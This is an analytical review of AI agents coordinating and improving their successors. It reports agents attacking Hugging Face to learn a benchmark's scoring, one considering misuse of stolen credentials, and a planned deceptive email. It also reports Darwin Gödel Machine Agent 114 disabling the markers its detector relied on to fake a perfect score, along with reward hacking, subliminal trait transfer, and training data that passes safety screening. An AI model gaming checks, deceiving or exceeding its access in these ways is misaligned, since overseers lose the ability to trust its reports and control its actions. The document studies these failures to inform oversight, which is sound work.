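Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, and less to steal answers. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The classifiers judged that 97 participants were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 were trying to help peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack.

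It is harder to tell whether the messages changed the agents' goals or only helped them coordinate. OpenAI's report lists messages that made other agents "deviate from their goal" among the causes. But before they found the board, most of the agents probably had the same problem, a task that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. A general way to cheat would have helped each agent with its own task.

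The best evidence of a change in goals is that some agents risked their own tasks for the group, but their choices mostly fit agents that still cared about their own scores and helped others when they had little to lose. Coordinators recruited agents for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail, and sometimes pressured them heavily. Many recruits had little budget left or assumed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. One with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on, but it too reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero. Another agent abandoned an experiment because the experiment might have spoiled that agent's own result.

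Agents also began to treat group approval as a substitute for instructions. One agent considered using stolen credentials beyond Hugging Face and noted that nothing on the board forbade it. Messages on the board could also spread restraint. When an agent asked for the group's consent before emailing a researcher under false pretences, ethical objections stopped the plan. Nearly all the participating agents knew the attack was outside their task, so the messages did not have to hide this.

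OpenAI trains its models to collaborate, which may explain much of the agents' willingness to help. To test whether the agents were already inclined to help or the board changed their goals, researchers could show some agents the board and others an irrelevant text of the same length, then remove the material and let each agent choose between its own task and another agent's. If the first group kept favouring other agents' tasks after all requests had stopped, its goal would have changed through transmission. The July records don't include such a comparison, and they fit coordination with a temporary shift in priorities at least as well as they fit a changed goal.

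### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Two months later, OpenAI itself organized the sharing. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down after a smooth start. They showed that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The proof took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, and a version that a computer could check took another 17.

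The agents worked in groups and exchanged messages within each group. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put that solution in their prompts. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to gather each group's most useful findings for a new round of prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. During the effort, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, so results saved as text could pass from one set of weights to another.

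This is a clearer case of accumulation than the July incident because later work explicitly started from earlier results, and a proof checker could expose errors at the end. OpenAI did not report a comparison with agents that worked alone, so how much the sharing contributed is unknown. People also chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when to combine their findings. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agents' goal changed.

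The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, though the methods were similar. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If a central idea came from outside, the run would be weaker evidence of what agents can build on their own.

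### How much learning agents lose

Agents in the Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If a message averaged 200 tokens, agents shared about 0.4 percent of what they wrote. This is about 40 times the share of learning that Pope assumed enters human culture, although brain updates and tokens are not equivalent. Most of the unshared output would be lost unless someone saved it.

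Ord puts GPT-4's training data at about 10 trillion tokens, so this one project produced 1.3 percent as much text. Much of that text must be dead ends and repeated work, since every agent starts with the same weights, and the July agents invented both message boards and mailboxes more than once. Pope is right that AI has wasted far less learning than humans have. But his argument that developers keep the results of training leaves out what agents learn while they work, and more of that is lost as developers run more agents for longer.

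A store of lost learning may also matter less than discovering how to use an existing channel, which is Kulveit's alternative. The July agents could write to the shared system from the start. Once one of them realized that folder names could carry messages, collaboration spread to more than 50 agents within a few hours. Like the ancestors in Kulveit's story, they had enough capacity before they discovered the method. However, the outer loop had for some time been strengthening their habit of looking for such methods, and the sudden growth in collaboration depended on that habit.

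## AI systems that design or train their successors

An AI system can shape a successor by changing the code that trains or runs it, or by writing the data it learns from. These methods can shape it more deeply than notes and messages, which change what an agent reads but not its weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

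People can read code changes, most of which affect how well or how efficiently a successor works. Training data also shapes how the successor behaves and what goals it pursues, and people may not be able to detect those effects by reading the data.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

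Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), some instructions, and two tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights never change, but the code around the model, called the scaffold, does. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
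2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test attempts, propose one improvement, and write it into its code to produce a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on another 140.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Human engineers might have made many of the same changes, such as letting the agent replace one passage in a file without overwriting the rest, or letting it try a task several times and having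 a model pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. When the original agent wrote every modification, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. When the system always built on its latest version and kept no archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The sequence of agents that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, so an outer loop that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned it.

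The evolved scaffold also outperformed the original with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0 to 33.0 percent.

### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes invented a tool call, including a report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold record markers whenever an agent really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored between 0 and 2, with higher scores for inventing less and using real tools more.

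In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Agents in its lineage had tried fixes such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had stopped recording the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing to penalize and the model could still invent tool calls. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when the code was visible.

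Agent 114 did perfectly on C, but C measured whether markers were absent, while the researchers wanted an agent that didn't make things up. This failure differs from that of an inner learner that does well on F and badly on C. A faster or better-informed outer loop using the same measure would only have selected Agent 114 sooner. The archive did preserve the code change, so people could read exactly what had happened.

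### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for improvements to many kinds of programs. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs each edited program, scores it, and stores it in a database that supplies examples for later prompts.

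One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training multiplies large matrices, which the chips process in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, using half of the matrix shapes collected from real work and keeping the other half for testing. Its rule made the multiplication 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The search took days, while such work had previously taken engineers months.

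Here an AI system clearly helps to train its successor, but it has little influence over the successor's behaviour. The rule chooses a tile size and leaves the multiplication unchanged, so it affects the cost of training much more than what the new model learns. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say they take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. They also propose training the next base models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves by searching, which would turn the results of a code search into training data.

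People still have to check that the score measures the right thing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal signals. The researchers typically started with a short run, found that results on held-out tests lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and worked out why before launching a larger run.

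### Hidden grades in AIDE²

The company Weco AI built this separation into its system, AIDE². Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe it explicitly as bi-level optimization. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed budget, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's scaffold. The system keeps a rewritten agent a only if it raises the average hidden score over T tasks:

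$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{private}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here x̂ₜ is the solution the agent chose to submit for task t. The public score corresponds to F and g corresponds to C, so an agent that only fits its solutions to the public examples gains nothing in the outer loop.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, one of which involved a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem not used in the selection. Among other changes, the final agent alternated between several styles of solution, while the original had always refined its current best. It also kept its prompts short. On two benchmarks, they were about 50 times shorter than the original's.

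Luck is a particular danger in this design, because an accepted rewrite becomes the basis for later ones. Suppose a useless rewrite has a 2 percent chance of beating the current agent by chance. Over 99 attempts, the probability of accepting at least one such rewrite is

$$1 - 0.98^{99} \approx 0.86$$

The results on outside benchmarks make it unlikely that the gains as a whole were luck, but they don't show which rewrites helped. Some of the accumulated code may do nothing. For instance, one accepted rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed a choice.

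Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which the outer loop had not scored. They asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the speedups held when the programs were used to train real networks. The original agent's speedups failed this check in 21 of 38 cases, the final agent's in 12, and the engineers' agent's in 15. The final agent's advantage over the human-designed one is therefore slight. One possible cause of the improvement over the original agent is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data will decide its score.

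The final agent also contained a patch it had added to keep one task's scoring program from crashing whenever a single test case failed. This patch repaired the evaluation, while Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine had disabled the measurement. Both agents could alter the process used to evaluate them, and a researcher could not have told from either score which kind of change had occurred.

For progress to accelerate, improved agents must become better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs each, its rewrites reached an average of 0.780, while those of the engineers' agent reached 0.782. These results show no clear acceleration, but three runs are too few to be conclusive.

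Other self-rewriting agents score higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two that solved 56.7 and 78.3 percent of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. They use different underlying models, so it is unclear from the scores how much of their advantage comes from a better outer loop.

### How well models choose experiments

Designing a successor also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from programming. The tested model only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single AI chip. The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time.

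Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Their main measure compares the computing time needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so models have recently improved most at reaching good results quickly.

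Most of the experiments combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks and the time limit may explain this as much as the models do.

The models had a clearer weakness in judging their results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was larger than the variation. This kind of error can mislead a loop like AIDE²'s.

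The tasks also came with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in a variant of four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted this harder version. But a laboratory that wants its next model to be honest faces something closer to the harder version, since it has no exact score for honesty.

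Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone could sustain accelerating progress then rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because work at leading laboratories uses far more than one chip and many of its results are harder to check.

### Data from an earlier model

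When a model writes its successor's training data, it can pass on traits that nobody sees in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported this effect. In the basic design, a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except properly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

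Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, it appeared for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on teacher and student having the same starting model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start from the same weights and that training the teacher changed its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the outputs for some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η towards the teacher's outputs on those inputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

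$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. This is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights. The calculation covers only one small step and does not show whether the effect is large enough to notice.

Experiments by Nief and colleagues suggest that it often isn't. They repeated the test with 10,000 lists of numbers and varied the training method. LoRA, a common method that needs little compute, freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction, whose capacity the user sets with a number called the rank. A preference for wolves, for example, began at 8.9 percent of answers, rose to 20.8 percent at rank 8 and 50.4 percent at rank 32, then fell to 22.0 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the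 researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended strongly on the system prompt. The student's preference for wolves reached 97.9 percent at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, but was 13.0 percent when the researchers tested the same student with no system prompt. Subliminal transfer therefore seems an unreliable way for traits to spread, although a test with the wrong prompt could miss a strong preference.

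Training on harmful data can change a model's behavior beyond the subject of that data. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found this "emergent misalignment" under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

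Training a model on bad code can make it misbehave in other areas too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn to write bad code without this broader misbehaviour, but only if the researchers add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary training tends to produce the broader misbehaviour because it fits the training data with a lower loss and withstands disturbances better.

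Screening the data before training does not remove the risk. In a stress test at Anthropic with a small research model, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data could pass safety screening and still make the model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026). The researchers were deliberately trying to defeat the screen, so the result does not show how often harmless-looking data causes misalignment by accident.

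### The laboratory as outer loop

In all of these systems, a laboratory decides what to measure and what to keep, even if a program makes the individual selections. The five questions about the strength of an outer loop get different answers for code and for data:

| Question | An AI system changes code | An AI system writes training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inner steps per outer update | One or more complete attempts at each test task | Up to a whole training run, with many weight updates |
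| Information | Scores and logs, followed by a decision to keep or reject | Results of screening the data and of testing the finished model |
| What the outer loop can change | Any line of code, which people can also restore | The data, or the model's weights through further training |
| Observation and intervention | People can read a change before it runs and stop a test | People can screen the data and stop training, but may not recognize harmful data |
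| What happens to the learning | Accepted code stays in later versions | It stays in the weights and can influence the data that the successor writes |

The decisions to accept or reject rewrites carry little information. AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, which gives about 0.37 bits per decision by the formula for pass-or-fail verdicts, or 36 bits for the whole run. The agent that wrote the rewrites had more information, because it also read the scores and the results of earlier tests. But those records concerned task performance, so they gave it little reason to remove a harmful habit that did not affect performance.

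If a scaffold's code contains a bad rule, an engineer can delete the rule and keep the rest. Nobody can remove one training document's influence from a network as cleanly, because it is mixed with everything else in the weights. The laboratory can retrain from an earlier copy, but first it has to notice the fault and find the data responsible. Both steps are difficult with a self-adapting model, which writes its own training data and updates its weights soon afterwards.

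### Ten generations

Small losses add up when each system helps to make the next. Suppose a desirable trait, such as honesty about failed tests, has a 95 percent chance of passing from one generation to the next, and nothing restores it after a loss. The chance that it survives ten generations is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The figure of 95 percent is only an illustration. Now let the laboratory test every generation, and let d be the chance that it notices the missing trait and restores it. If each test looks only for new losses, the chance of survival becomes

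$$(0.95 + 0.05\,d)^{10}$$

because a loss that slips through once is never examined again. A better method compares every generation with the original standard, so that an old loss gets another chance of discovery. If xₙ is the probability that generation n has the trait after testing, then

$$x_{n+1} = 0.95\,x_n + d\,(1 - 0.95\,x_n)$$

| Chance of catching and repairing a loss | Trait present after ten generations, testing for new losses only | Trait present after ten generations, testing against the original standard |
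|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% |

A test against the original standard that misses half of all losses does as well as a test for new losses that misses only a tenth, provided its misses are independent across generations. If the test cannot detect a certain kind of fault, it will miss that fault in every generation, and repeating it will not help. Suppose no test can detect half of all losses. Even if the laboratory catches all the rest, the probability that the trait survives ten generations is only 0.975¹⁰, or 78 percent.

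Existing checks have substantial gaps. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports a test with 11 AI safety research projects with sabotaged code. Given one sabotaged project and one sound one, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People working with AI assistance did slightly worse. If the auditor is itself a product of the previous generation, a fault that makes it less careful also lowers d for every later generation.

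A harmful trait with a 95 percent chance of passing to each new generation also has only a 60 percent chance of lasting ten generations, unless something favours it. A harmful trait that raises the score is more likely to last, because the outer loop keeps selecting the systems that have it. Agent 114's trick would probably have spread this way if nobody had read its code.

### Pope and Mowshowitz on AI-made improvements

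In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope accepts that AI systems could sharply speed up AI progress by contributing to research and by seeking out or refining their own training data. He expects smaller jumps than human culture produced, since neither would suddenly make use of a vast amount of learning that had previously been wasted. He also expects developers to have time to experiment, because early forms of both already exist.

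For research, he argues that methods for aligning models mostly keep working as models become more capable. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances, such as better rules for dividing computation between a model's size and its data. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs, although the people who made the advances had not tried to protect the alignment methods. For example, adding a system that looks up documents might make the settings of a method that trains a model on human preferences unsuitable, but engineers could adjust them.

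Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new architecture may need new tools to examine it. He also thinks researchers should test his claim by picking an alignment method and a capability advance at random and measuring how much they interfere.

He considers data refinement riskier, because current models get their goals and values mainly from data and much less from their architecture or optimizer. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and models already learn from an enormous variety of internet text without losing their alignment. He is less sure about the longer-term effects of training each model on the previous model's output.

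Mowshowitz disputes the reassurance about speed. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, but faster and in many copies, he would expect them to accelerate development by orders of magnitude. He also thinks Pope's argument from experiments is circular. The worry is that current alignment methods, which everyone agrees work tolerably on current models, will fail on much more capable ones. The success of the 88 pairs would be only weak evidence against that, because all the models involved have similar abilities. He adds that a more capable model may absorb harmful data more thoroughly.

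One commenter replied that fast progress in AI is not enough to reproduce the human case, because an inner learner would have to get far ahead of the loop that corrects it, and better AI could also strengthen that loop. This condition is important, but the commenter did not show that laboratories will use enough of the new capability for correction.

Evidence since 2023 mostly supports Pope on code. AlphaEvolve's tile rule could hardly have affected Gemini's alignment, and AIDE²'s rewrites reduced reward hacking even though they weren't selected for that. AI systems have also begun to improve alignment methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that searched for better ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models. Anthropic says in its technical report that the agents' methods improved safety scores while preserving capability,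 and that the best one outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

That last result bears directly on the dispute, but a 4.5-fold increase in size is small compared with the changes that worry Mowshowitz. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a normal part of making a capable model. Nobody yet knows whether these methods would hold up through that stage of training or in the next generation of models.

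In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers measure how far this closes the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that a team of automated researchers closed 97 percent of that gap. This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants a trusted older model to supervise its successor, at least where researchers can measure success, as they could here.

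The evidence on data confirms Pope's view that data is the riskier route, but it is less favourable to his optimism. Emergent misalignment shows that training on one kind of task can change behaviour on very different ones. His observation about internet text still holds for ordinary data, since most documents do not ruin a model. But it is less reassuring when a capable system chooses or writes the data, because a small and unusual set may then make up much of a training stage. Developers have partial remedies. The same digest reports that mixing in other data reduces emergent misalignment on standard tests, as does training on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour.

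Pope also expected that AI systems could not refine their data very far without running new experiments. TasteVal suggests that this limit is weakening, since models can now choose useful experiments and learn from the results. A speed multiplier of 2.3 is far below the orders of magnitude that Mowshowitz had in mind. If it kept doubling every three months, it would reach 10 in a little over six months, but that assumes the trend continues on much harder research.

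### Waiting between generations

Jaffe and Sherburn note that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track automated AI research as a capability. A laboratory can also control the pace of this research directly, by delaying a new model's training or limiting what the model may do once trained.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait strengthens the outer loop if staff use the time to run tests that could change their decision about letting the model help build the next one.

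The six-week training delay may do little to slow progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not what the company might learn about safety in the meantime.

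Waiting periods tied to new models also do not cover changes to scaffolds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so they miss any scaffold that agents rewrite between assessments. It proposes an experiment that keeps the model fixed and varies only the scaffold. AIDE² made all seven of its accepted improvements in eight days without training a new model, so none of them would have started a 14-day wait.
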